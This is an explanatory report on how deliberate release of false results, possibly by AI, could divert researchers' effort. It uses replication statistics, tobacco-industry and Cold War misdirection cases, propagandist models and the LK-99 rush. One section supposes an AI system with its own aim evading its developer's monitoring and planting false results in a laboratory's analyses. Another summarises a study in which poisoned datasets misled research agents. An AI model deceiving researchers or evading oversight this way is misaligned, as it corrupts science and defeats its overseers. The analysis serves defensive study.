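# How vulnerable scientific replication is to deliberate distraction by capable AI

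## How does science check a claim, and what would deliberate distraction be?

Replication means repeating a study with new data or new samples to see whether its result recurs. Science relies on it to find wrong results, along with peer review, in which specialists read a paper before a journal accepts it, and the criticism that readers publish afterwards. All of this takes the time of trained people, and no field has many to spare. Deliberate distraction is the release of false results to make researchers spend effort on them. Somebody could use it to slow a field down, or steer it away from a line of work, because scientists might spend months testing the results. A distractor may release false results solely to have them checked, whereas a scientist who commits ordinary fraud usually wants a publication, a grant or a post, and hopes that nobody will check.

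### The life of a claim

Suppose a materials group reports that a cheap coating doubles the life of a battery. The group first posts a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, on a server such as arXiv or bioRxiv. Moderators there check whether the manuscript is a scientific paper on a suitable subject, but they do not test the coating. Other battery laboratories can act on the claim as soon as the preprint is posted.

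The group then sends the manuscript to a journal, where an editor typically asks two or three specialists to review it. They consider whether the method could support the conclusion, whether the statistics look right and whether the result is new enough to publish. They mostly take the data on trust and do not repeat any laboratory work. They also miss errors in the manuscript itself. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight deliberate errors into a paper, and no reviewer spotted more than five.

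Once the paper is out, anyone with the original data and code can attempt a reanalysis, which checks the result without a new experiment. A reanalysis can expose a miscalculation or inconsistent numbers, but an invented dataset with no internal contradictions will pass. In a replication, another laboratory makes the coating and wears out its own batteries. A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea by a different method. If a conceptual replication fails, the original authors can blame the change of method, so, as *Psychology, replication & beyond* points out, the failure has fewer clear implications for their study.

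Most results never get a direct replication. In psychology, according to the same article, 1.07% of papers were replications of any kind and only 18% of those were direct, or about one paper in 500. *The role of replication studies in ecology* puts the share of replications at 0.1% in education and 0.023% in ecology, where the site may be remote and the ecosystem may have changed since the original study. Replication is becoming more common slowly, if at all. Garcia, Lovellette and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research*, counted 63 replications among 2,516 papers from 2019 to 2025, or 2.5%, compared with 2.38% in the decade before. Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, searched ten years of papers at 13 venues and found 24 replications, all of them conceptual.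 Even prominent studies often go unchecked. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* cites earlier surveys of prominent medical studies in which 24% to 58% had no later study to confirm or contradict them.

These counts leave out unpublished checks. Garcia and colleagues describe a 2016 survey of 73 computing-education researchers, in which 40% had tried and failed to replicate someone else's result but only 18% had ever published a replication. Evidently, some failed replications go unpublished, so other researchers aren't warned about the results in doubt.

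A failed replication does not settle much by itself. The largest recent replication effort in the social sciences, the SCORE programme, involved 865 researchers, as Karolinska Institutet reported in *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), started from a pool of 3,900 papers and completed replications for 164. About half of those (49.3%) replicated by the usual test of statistical significance, and between 28.6% and 74.8% did by other reasonable measures. A replication can also fail because of chance, poor design or some difference between the studies that nobody thought important, so a failure gives specialists a reason for caution but seldom proves that anyone lied.

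The remaining check is post-publication review, in which readers criticise a paper publicly, on sites such as PubPeer or on social media. *Better nanoscience through open, collaborative, and critical discussions* explains that any researcher can join in, anonymously or not. Readers also complain directly to journals, and one editor-in-chief writes in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* that whistleblowers frequently report suspicious articles. The editor can then publish a correction if the error is small and the conclusion still holds, or retract the paper, which means formally withdrawing it. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* sets out this distinction. Under the *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a committee of editors and publishers, a retraction needs clear evidence that the findings are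 unreliable, and honest error is sufficient grounds.

These checks differ in how easily a false result can pass them. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the difference as a likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(convincing | true) / P(convincing | false)

The numerator is the probability that a true result looks convincing, and the denominator is the same probability for a false one. Kamitani and Shirakawa's example is software that reconstructs, from a brain scan, the picture a person was looking at. If judges ask only whether the output looks realistic, genuine reconstructions might pass 95% of the time and spurious ones 90%. The ratio is then 1.06, so a pass is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If the judges must instead use the output to pick the right picture out of a hundred, genuine reconstructions might succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%,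 for a ratio of 90. Peer review of a well-written fabrication resembles the test of realism. Replication is more like picking out the picture, because the fabricator does not control what happens in somebody else's laboratory. Kamitani and Shirakawa are mainly concerned with AI output that is unintentionally false. A deliberate fabricator would be trying to raise the denominator by making false results look more convincing.

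### Invented, mistaken and overstated results

The US rule on misconduct in federally supported health research, printed in the Federal Register (2024), defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". A finding of misconduct requires proof that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2024) expressly excludes honest error.

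Hype is the overstatement of a result's size, certainty or importance, and it can happen without any invented numbers. The SCORE replications give some idea of how common overstatement is. The median effect in the original studies was a correlation of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and in the replications it was 0.10. Part of that fall is a statistical artefact, because the project replicated only positive results. Selective publication and small samples, neither of which requires fraud, are among the usual explanations for the rest.

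On the day a claim is released, outsiders mostly cannot tell whether it is a deliberate deception, an honest mistake or hype. A laboratory that decides to test the battery coating buys the same chemicals whether the authors invented the data, the authors misread an instrument or the press office exaggerated the result. When a Korean team announced in 2023 that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature, other groups began trying to make it before anybody knew what had gone wrong. Honest mistakes and hyped claims are therefore good evidence of how researchers respond to a striking result and how much time and money they spend testing it.

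Cases of honest error are weaker evidence of how long a fabrication would last, because an honest author can share samples, answer questions and withdraw the claim, while a fabricator has reason to stall. Exposed frauds are better evidence, although the record omits frauds that nobody has exposed. A retraction alone doesn't show whether a paper was fraudulent or mistaken. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* cites a 2012 analysis that attributed 21.3% of 2,047 biomedical retractions to error.

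### From release to formal correction

Four moments mark the course of a false claim.

| Moment | What happens | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The claim appears in public, often as a preprint | Both lags begin |
| First doubt | Somebody publishes a well-founded objection | Detection lag ends |
| Specialists' consensus | Most people working on the question stop believing the claim | Most testing stops |
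| Formal correction | The journal retracts the paper, or the authors withdraw the preprint | Correction lag ends |

Detection lag is the time from release to the first well-founded public doubt, and correction lag is the time from release to formal retraction or withdrawal. Diverted effort is the time and money people spend testing the false result or building on it, measured where possible in person-years (one person working full time for a year).

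Correction lags are a poor measure of wasted effort. A journal may take years to retract a paper that every specialist dismissed within weeks, in which case a long lag goes with little waste. Publishers are slow to act. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that they had decided on less than a third of almost 900 flagged papers over a median of more than three years. The delay mainly harms people outside the specialty, who never heard that specialists had dismissed the paper and go on citing it or planning work around it.

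Kamitani and Shirakawa offer a simple model of what happens after a finding is released. It has one rate at which researchers produce convincing results and another at which the community verifies them. Belief in a false finding fades exponentially, a form they chose for its simplicity and did not derive. Across a whole field, the total amount of false belief at any time is roughly the rate at which false findings appear, times the average overestimate each one carries, times how long each one lasts. If a thousand false papers appear each year and each survives for three years, about three thousand are in circulation at any time. Kamitani and Shirakawa assume that AI will speed up production more than verification, because verification needs independent data and human scrutiny. They acknowledge that the problem is weaker where independent checking is easy, as with a mathematical proof that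 a computer can verify.

### Three routes to distraction

The most visible way to distract scientists is to make a single striking claim that many teams drop their work to test. The claim has to matter a great deal if true, and it has to look testable with equipment the teams already own. The weakness of this method is that the teams it diverts also expose the claim as false, so the loss may be large but is likely to be short. Early exposure matters little to the distractor, because the teams have already spent weeks on testing.

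A flood of minor false papers can distract researchers even if hardly anyone believes any one of them, because it takes up the time of moderators, editors, reviewers and anyone else who has to sift the literature. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) likens the surge of machine-written review articles to a denial-of-service attack, which knocks out a website by sending it more traffic than it can handle. The flood need not be meant as a distraction. Paper mills, businesses that produce fake or low-quality papers and sell authorship of them, flood journals for profit. In *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* (July 2026), Lacsina reported that a screening tool had flagged 250,000 papers with signs of coming from paper mills, though a flag does not prove that a paper came from one. A distractor could flood journals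 on purpose. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, warns that organisations with a financial interest could use AI to mass-produce misleading material, so that repeated claims look like agreement while careful rebuttals take a great deal of time.

The quiet falsehood is a false result or dataset that is too dull for anyone to test but useful enough for others to build on. Here the distractor does want people to believe the claim, and needs it to go undetected for a long time. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested a version of this in a contained setting. They placed altered datasets where AI agents, working on ordinary research questions for honest users, might find them. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent's final write-up included the false conclusion without a caveat, and agents flagged the manipulation in only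 6%. They argue that corrupting a literature used to take a company's money, ghostwriters and compliant academics, but that honest scientists with AI tools could now spread a falsehood without being paid or knowing they were doing it. However, when the agents had to audit where the data came from, the attack's rate of full success fell to zero.

### A person using an AI, or an AI with its own aim

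Two kinds of actor could attempt this. The first is a person, company or state that uses an AI system as a tool. Humans choose the aim in this case, and they need a motive, must get the system to cooperate, and may have reputations and careers to lose. Misconduct rules constrain only some of them. The US rule covers research that the Public Health Service supports and relies on institutions to investigate, so it has little power over an anonymous outsider who posts a fabricated preprint without a grant or an employer's backing.

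The other is an AI system pursuing an aim that neither its developer nor its user gave it. Such a system would not need a human who wanted the distraction, but it would need accounts, an identity to publish under, and enough freedom from its developer's monitoring to carry out a plan. Unlike an outsider, a system that already analyses data for a laboratory could put a false result into that laboratory's own work, and the scientists would publish it in good faith under their own names.

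The agents in the experiments of Gyevnár and colleagues belong to neither kind, because they were not trying to mislead anybody and only passed on a falsehood that somebody else had planted. Evidence that AI systems can fabricate convincingly, or can be fooled, helps show what either actor could achieve. Whether an AI system would ever try to distract researchers is a separate question, and an estimate of diverted effort has to assume an attempt.

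### What an estimate needs

The diverted effort D, in person-years, is roughly

D = N × (v + s × m × w)

where

- N is the number of false results that the distractor releases;
- v is the time that moderators, editors and reviewers spend on each one, including those they reject;
- s is the share that gets past them;
- m is the average number of teams that then test or build on each survivor;
- w is the person-years that each team spends before it stops.

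Different kinds of distraction can take up similar amounts of researchers' time, as in these examples with invented round figures. If a hundred two-person teams test one striking claim for a month, the work takes about 17 person-years. If an inconspicuous false claim misleads a ten-person laboratory for two years, the laboratory loses 20 person-years. Ten thousand minor papers that each need ten hours of reviewing take between 55 and 60 person-years, even if reviewers reject them all.

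The formula omits several factors. One is the size of the field, because losing 20 person-years would cripple a specialty of 30 people but barely affect cancer research. Another is what the researchers would otherwise have done, and some of them learn a useful technique while chasing a false result, which offsets part of the loss. The terms also depend on one another. When more teams test a claim, one of them exposes it sooner, which shortens w for the rest. After a few false claims are exposed, researchers will respond less readily to the next surprising claim, which lowers m but also delays the testing of surprising claims that are true.

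## Has anyone misdirected researchers on purpose before?

Most known frauds, including the output of paper mills, were motivated by career or profit, so they are a poor guide to what deliberate misdirection could achieve. Two campaigns aimed at least partly to misdirect. American tobacco companies paid for research on causes of lung disease other than smoking, and the US government passed misleading nerve-agent research to the Soviet Union. Neither is an exact case of deliberate distraction. The tobacco companies relied heavily on true results and mainly wanted to influence the public and legislators. The nerve-agent operation mixed genuine documents with false ones and was also meant to catch spies.

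### Tobacco money and the other causes of lung disease

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton", and the next year doctors at a New York hospital reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts the tobacco industry's response, drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The heads of six companies hired a public relations firm and in 1954 set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little. The committee officially supported research on tobacco and health, but it mostly looked for, funded and publicised work that contradicted the growing consensus, although the companies' own research had already linked smoking to various health risks. In its first year it sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000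 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John W. Hill, the head of the public relations firm, had persuaded the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. They had a model in the sugar industry, which had been funding favourable research through a foundation since 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954.

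Much of the work was sound. For example, the committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The companies could use his finding to make smoking look less important. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) gives this technique its name and lists other causes that the industry promoted, including air pollution, coal smoke and early marriage. When the argument moved on to second-hand smoke, the industry added pesticides, household chemicals and radon.

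Some of the tobacco industry's research was much less respectable. In *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues (2011) compared the company's published studies of additives with its internal documents and concluded that readers cannot take the studies at face value. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes how another industry body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, paid for projects that played down the harm of second-hand smoke to people in inner-city housing. In these examples, at least, the science was better when it wasn't about the companies' own products.

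O'Connor and Freeborn use probability to explain how accurate research can mislead a rational person. Their example is Coca-Cola, which funded research on exercise and obesity. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 0.4 to the claim that inactivity does. On learning that obesity has risen, this person should raise the probability for sugary drinks to about 0.77, because something must explain the rise. If good research then establishes that inactivity is a cause, the probability for drinks should fall to about 0.63, because inactivity explains part of the rise. The person has been told nothing false, but is misled by hearing a great deal about one cause and too little about the other.

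The evidence of intent is strong because litigation and whistleblowers made the companies' internal documents public. Researchers began publishing studies of these documents in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the committee (by then the Council for Tobacco Research), the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Tobacco Institute. A 2006 court ruling barred US companies from re-creating these organizations, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

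It is much harder to say how much scientific effort the money diverted. The companies spent large sums, but even an exact total would not measure the diversion, because some of the scientists they paid would have studied the same subjects anyway and the asbestos work was worth doing. The effect on the public is uncertain too. Weatherall and colleagues point out that smoking was part of the culture, even among doctors and legislators, and that the industry gave a lot of money to politicians. Regulation might have come slowly even without the research the companies funded.

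### Operation Shocker

The American operation, code-named Shocker, was closer to deliberate distraction, because its planners hoped that Soviet chemists would spend time on something that could not work. In 1959 the FBI arranged for an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to meet a suspected Soviet spy at a volleyball game in Washington. For more than twenty years, Cassidy pretended to be a traitor who wanted money. His Soviet handlers told him what they wanted, and a secret Pentagon committee decided what he could give them. He first earned their trust with genuine data on American nerve agents. By 1964 he could start steering them towards an agent that American officials believed nobody could make stable enough for a weapon. He handed over more than 4,000 documents on it, some about real research and some about research that had never taken place.

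Most of the public story comes from *Cassidy's Run* (2000), a book by the journalist David Wise, and its reviewers disagree about what the operation was for. Publishers Weekly says the aim was to sidetrack the Soviet chemical weapons programme. Kirkus Reviews lists three espionage purposes: to expose Soviet spies, to learn how they worked in the United States and to keep them too busy to recruit real agents. Only part of Cassidy's career involved nerve gas.

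There is very little evidence of how much effort the deception wasted. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many Soviet chemists pursued the false leads, for how long or at what cost. The Americans supplied 4,000 documents, but Soviet chemists may have ignored most of them.

The operation may also have backfired. Wise implies that the false trail contributed to the Soviet development of the extremely potent Novichok nerve agents. In its description of *Cassidy's Run* (2000), his publisher, Penguin Random House, says only that the ploy "could have spurred Moscow" to create them. The claim is true only if Soviet chemists acted on Cassidy's documents and that work led them to Novichok when their existing research would not have. Wise did interview Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who spent three decades in the Soviet programme, but the claim is still best treated as a possibility. Kirkus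 Reviews thought Wise weakest on the operation's wider significance.

There is similar doubt about the effect of a second American deception. Through Dmitri Polyakov, a double agent in Soviet military intelligence, the FBI spread the false story that the United States was secretly continuing the biological weapons programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme around this time, and Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the deception had backfired. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives reasons to doubt that any single story was decisive. Soviet security officers told weapons scientists that the American programme was still running, but Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services would have known it had stopped. The Soviet military distrusted Nixon's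 announcement anyway, and Soviet biologists who had fallen behind in genetics saw military funding as a way to catch up. The official records are still classified.

Both operations show a risk in distracting capable scientists. The distractor may be wrong about which leads are worthless, and scientists trying to reproduce a false result may make a real, related discovery. But the Soviet case is a poor guide to how long a distraction would last in open science. Soviet weapons chemists worked in secret and could not compare notes with laboratories abroad, whereas academic groups that fail to reproduce a result can tell one another within days.

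### Modelling a propagandist

In the historical cases, nobody can separate the effect of misdirection from everything else that was happening, so some philosophers have turned to simulations. These build on a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, which the philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted to science.

1. A group of scientists must choose between two options, such as an old treatment A and a new treatment B. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B works with probability 0.5 + ε, so it is slightly better, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε.
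2. Each scientist starts with a random credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is better. Those above 0.5 use B. The rest use A and learn nothing new.
3. Each scientist using B tries it n times and shares the number of successes with the colleagues in his or her network.
4. Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins. The simulation stops when all of them have given up on B or all have a credence in B above 0.99.

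For a study with s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule takes a simple form here:

new odds that B is better = old odds × ((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(s − f)

If B works 55% of the time, each success multiplies the odds by 11/9, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same factor. A run of bad luck can lead the whole group to abandon B even when everyone is honest.

Holman and Bruner's *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (2015) adds a dishonest member to the scientists' network. This agent never changes its mind, and its results come from a source that favours the worse option. The honest scientists treat these results like any others, and the group never converges on the truth. Holman and Bruner explored two remedies, including letting scientists choose whom to trust. Weatherall and colleagues add that scientists in this model do better when they are well connected to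 one another, and that large studies help because they make a biased colleague's numbers look more obviously improbable.

Industry can mislead a network of scientists even if all of them are honest. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) models a company that gives money to scientists whose methods already tend to produce the results it likes. The model is based on a real case involving a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Industry funded studies that measured heart rhythm, and these found that the drugs worked well. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs substantially increased them. The funding can work without changing any scientist's opinion, because the favoured scientists publish more and train more students. Of the models, this is probably the closest to steering a field, since it changes which research gets done.

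Weatherall and colleagues model a propagandist who misleads policy makers without influencing the scientists. The policy makers do no experiments, start out sceptical of B and hear from some or all of the scientists. The propagandist sees every result and, in each round, shows them only those in which B succeeded less than half the time. The policy makers update their beliefs on all the results they receive. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly concluded that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse.

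### How true results can mislead

This works because some studies give misleading results by chance. Suppose that B succeeds 55% of the time and that scientists run 100 studies of ten trials each. By chance, about 26 of them will have fewer than five successes. Those 26 studies average about 3.5 successes, so anyone who sees only them will think that B works 35% of the time. The table gives the odds for a policy maker who begins undecided and sees typical results.

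| What the policy maker sees | Successes | Resulting odds on B being better |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 studies | 550 of 1,000 | About 500 million to 1 for |
| Only the 26 convenient studies | 91 of 260 | About 6 million to 1 against |
| Half of all the studies, plus the 26 from the propagandist | 366 of 760 | About 275 to 1 against |
| All 100 studies, plus the 26 again from the propagandist | 641 of 1,260 | About 80 to 1 for |

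Some studies count twice in the last two rows, as they do in the main version of the model, on the grounds that repetition makes evidence more persuasive in real life. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern was similar. The rows also illustrate one of their main findings, that policy makers are harder to fool when they listen to more of the scientists.

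Larger studies leave the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. Only about 13% of 100-trial studies would show fewer than half successes, so if the scientists divided the same 1,000 trials into ten large studies, the propagandist would have one or two convenient results to pass on instead of 26. A larger difference between the treatments also reduces the number of misleading results. Adding scientists often makes things worse if each policy maker still listens to the same number of them, because the extra scientists produce more flukes for the propagandist to find.

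In another version, the propagandist runs honest experiments but publishes only the convenient ones. This strategy works best when each study is as small as possible. With 1,000 trials available, the propagandist could run 1,000 single-trial studies and publish only the 450 or so failures, making it appear that B never worked. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B, leaving the propagandist with nothing to publish.

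### What the models leave out

These models track beliefs rather than working hours, so they cannot be used to estimate how much effort is diverted. In Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, the propagandist doesn't take up any of the scientists' time. If the misled policy makers ran a funding agency, they might move grants away from B and cost the scientists time, but the model doesn't include that step. It also has only two options. No surprising claims come from outside to draw scientists away from other work, and nobody repeats a study because it looks suspicious.

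The policy makers in the model are also unusually trusting. They never ask who sent a result or why, and they cannot stop listening to a source that keeps sending results unfavourable to B. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that real people might allow for filtered evidence, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

Finally, Weatherall and colleagues do not model fabrication. They argue that fraud is riskier than selective sharing and often less effective, which is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect and a large literature to pick from. It is less convincing for an anonymous distractor, who has little reputation to lose. Selective sharing also depends on luck, because the propagandist has to wait for honest scientists to produce a misleading result, which large studies rarely do. A fabricator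 can invent a large study with any result they want.

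## When do researchers drop their own work to test a claim?

Most new claims don't change what scientists are working on, but a few set off a rush of research. In the best-documented recent case, laboratories in Asia, Europe and North America made, tested and largely explained LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor, within four weeks. Cold fusion in 1989 and a false signal at the Large Hadron Collider in 2015 also set off rushes. Nobody has shown that any of the three cases involved fabrication.

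### Four weeks of LK-99

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance and expels magnetic fields, so it can float above a magnet. Every confirmed superconductor needs either very low temperatures or very high pressure. On 22 July 2023, two overlapping groups posted preprints about LK-99, a lead mineral in which copper replaces some of the lead. *Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) offered several kinds of evidence, which *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues, 2023) lists: a video of a sample partly levitating, two unusual magnetic readings, a sharp drop in resistance near 400 K (127 °C), and sudden jumps in voltage as the current rose.

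The recipe for LK-99 looked easy. A laboratory had to bake lead oxide with lead sulfate, bake copper with phosphorus, then mix the two products and bake them again. The whole process takes 53 to 68 hours, according to Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Academia Begins LK-99 Production*.

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| April | A Korean journal publishes a paper on LK-99, which few people notice |
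| 22 July | The two preprints appear on arXiv |
| 31 July | Groups in India and China post the first failed replications, and theorists post encouraging calculations |
| 1 August | A video from a Chinese university appears to show a fragment levitating |
| 2 August | South Korea's superconductivity society sets up a verification committee |
| 6 August | A Peking University group explains the partial levitation by ordinary magnetism |
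| 8 August | A Beijing group attributes the drop in resistance to an impurity |
| 11 August | A German group reports making pure crystals, which are insulators |
| 16 August | *Nature* reports that LK-99 is not a superconductor |
| 14 September | The Korean committee announces that none of six laboratories found superconductivity |
| 13 December | The committee publishes its final report, covering eight laboratories |

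The first groups to respond were small and quick. *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (Kumar, Karn and Awana, 2023), from India's National Physical Laboratory, appeared nine days after the preprints. A piece of the group's sample did not levitate when placed on a magnet. A group at Beihang University in Beijing found that its sample behaved like a semiconductor. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (Timokhin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Manchester, also reported no sign of superconductivity.

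Amateurs also tried to replicate the room-temperature superconductor. Vice's *DIY Scientists and Institutions Are Racing to Replicate the Room-Temperature Superconductor* describes an online list that, in early August, had seven attempts by institutions and seven by amateurs. Some of the institutional entries were based only on chat logs or Twitter comments. One amateur, an engineer at a space company, livestreamed the work. Another, who claimed to be a soil scientist in Russia, used a flower pot and posted photographs of a sample that seemed to float.

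Several apparent successes kept hopes up. The video of 1 August, said to come from researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, drew more than four million views, and the odds of a successful replication briefly reached 60% on a prediction market. Many of the other viral levitation videos were fake. A more serious claim came from Southeast University in Nanjing, whose preprint, *Observation of zero resistance above 100° K in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (2023), describes zero resistance at temperatures far below room temperature but still remarkable for this kind of material. Critics replied that the instruments were not sensitive enough to distinguish zero resistance from very low resistance.

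Theorists added to the excitement. Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated that LK-99 might have "flat bands", an electronic structure that sometimes accompanies superconductivity. Griffin announced the paper with a clip of Barack Obama dropping a microphone (Harris, 2023, *'Room-temperature superconductor' LK-99 fails replication tests*). Griffin told Vice that the calculation was not evidence of superconductivity, but fans on social media took it as good news.

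### How an impurity explained the effects

The impurity was copper sulfide, a by-product of the recipe, and the Korean team had acknowledged that their sample contained it. Copper sulfide changes crystal structure at about 385 K. Harris reports that Wei Wu, Jianlin Luo and colleagues in Beijing measured a mixture of copper sulfide and LK-99 and saw the resistance fall sharply at about that temperature, much as it had in the Korean data. The physicist Michael Fuhrer called their result "the final nail in the coffin".

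In November, Habamahoro and colleagues at the University of Houston reported a more careful test, noting that most of the earlier experiments "were done in haste". They made two samples by following the published recipe closely, both of which contained copper sulfide, and used a different method to make a third without it. Together, the two impure samples reproduced all the anomalies except the levitation, at least qualitatively, and so did pure copper sulfide. The sample without copper sulfide showed none of the anomalies and barely conducted electricity. The jumps in voltage occurred because the current warmed the sample until the copper sulfide changed structure.

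Some laboratories started testing only after most specialists had made up their minds. The Korean committee's members could not get lead sulfate until mid-August, so six laboratories began making samples in the same week that *Nature* published its verdict. KED Global's *Academics say no scientific proof for LK-99 as superconductor* (2023) reports that the Korean verification took four months and that the original team never supplied samples. The company behind LK-99 did not concede. It revised one of its preprints on 11 August, but the head of the Korean society said the revision only added some theory.

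### How many teams, and for how long?

Nobody kept a full register of the attempts, but about 25 teams are documented. About a dozen groups posted experimental preprints by the end of August. Asia Business Daily's *Superconductivity Society Verification Committee* lists another eight laboratories that took part in the Korean verification. At least five more professional teams made samples or set out to make them, including groups in Prague, in Houston and at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

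The true number is almost certainly higher. Jennifer Fowlie of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory told Vice in early August that many university laboratories had probably made samples already without announcing it. Fowlie thought that thousands of laboratories could make them and that hundreds already made similar materials. A reasonable guess is 100 teams, but 50 or 200 would fit the evidence about as well.

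The estimate of time per team is a little more certain. Kumar and colleagues had a first result within nine days. The Korean society forecast about two weeks to make samples and another seven to ten days to measure them. The Indian, Manchester and Houston preprints have three, five and seven authors respectively, and people can do other work while a furnace runs. If four people per team gave half their time for three and a half weeks, each team spent seven person-weeks. At 46 working weeks to the year, that comes to about four person-years for the 25 documented teams and about 15 for 100 teams. Both totals leave out theorists and amateurs, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

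Not all of this time came out of other projects. Checking LK-99 was close to normal work for the group that wrote the Indian preprint. The preprint's senior author, V. P. S. Awana, had already written about two earlier claims of room-temperature superconductivity that other laboratories failed to reproduce.

### Cold fusion, before preprint servers

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water using a palladium electrode, and they reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Their paper had not yet come out and arXiv did not open until 1991, so other laboratories worked from press reports and faxed copies of the manuscript.

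False successes followed here as well. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology announced that it had detected neutrons, which fusion should produce, but withdrew the announcement within days because its detector was responding to heat. At an American Physical Society meeting in early May, a team from the California Institute of Technology reported that its careful attempts had failed, and most physicists stopped taking the original claim seriously. That November, a panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a useful new energy source. A small community of believers has kept working on the idea ever since.

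Most specialists needed nearly six weeks to reject cold fusion and less than four to reject LK-99. Preprints may have sped up the rejection of LK-99, but two cases can't establish that. It is also harder to reliably measure the small excess of heat claimed for cold fusion than to see whether a sample of LK-99 floats over a magnet.

### The 750 GeV bump

The rush of 2015 was different because hardly anyone who took part could test the claim. On 15 December the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, reported more photon pairs than expected with a combined mass of about 750 GeV, or 800 times the mass of a proton. A new particle that decayed into two photons would produce such an excess.

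*What Makes A Discovery* (2023) puts the probability of such a bump arising at that mass by chance alone at 0.00005 for the ATLAS data and 0.0003 for the CMS data. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because a bump could have appeared in many other places. If, to use the essay's illustrative figure, physicists' searches gave about 10,000 opportunities for a chance bump, the probability that an anomaly this unlikely would turn up somewhere was around 5%. Physicists seem to have understood this at the time. According to the essay, even the greatest enthusiasts put the probability of a new particle at no more than 50%.

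By January 2016, physicists had written so many papers on what the unconfirmed particle behind the 750 GeV diphoton excess might be that *Re-examining the significance of the 750 GeV diphoton excess at ATLAS* (2016) called the list "too long to mention". That paper also discusses an analysis in which treating the background differently made the ATLAS bump much less impressive. By August, the experiments had collected more data and the bump had disappeared.

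### A model of how the papers pile up

Particle physicists call this behaviour ambulance chasing. *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing* (Backović, 2016) treats the number of papers that appear on day *t* after an announcement as random, with an average μ(*t*) that falls as interest fades and untried ideas run out. The expected total after *T* days, N(*T*), is the sum of the daily averages. Backović modelled the decline in interest in two ways.

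- If it falls roughly as 1/*t*, then N(*T*) = *a* × H(*bT*). Here H(*n*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, extended to values between whole numbers. The total keeps growing, but ever more slowly, like a logarithm.
- If it falls exponentially, then N(*T*) = *A* × (1 − e^(−*BT*)), and the total levels off at *A*.

Backović found the constants *a*, *b*, *A* and *B* by fitting the curves to nine episodes that began between 2007 and 2015, counting the papers that cited each original announcement. This count includes perhaps ten papers per episode that don't belong. Both curves fitted all nine episodes reasonably well. The exponential curve described whole episodes better, while the logarithmic curve better predicted how an episode would continue.

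A logarithmic curve fitted to the first 50 days of papers on the 750 GeV bump predicted 271 ± 33 papers by 1 June 2016 and 304 ± 34 by 1 September, assuming no new announcement. These forecasts imply that each doubling of the elapsed time adds only about 50 papers, and that about two-thirds of the June total had already appeared in the first 50 days. Theorists evidently write most of their papers on such a claim early, well before anyone can settle the question.

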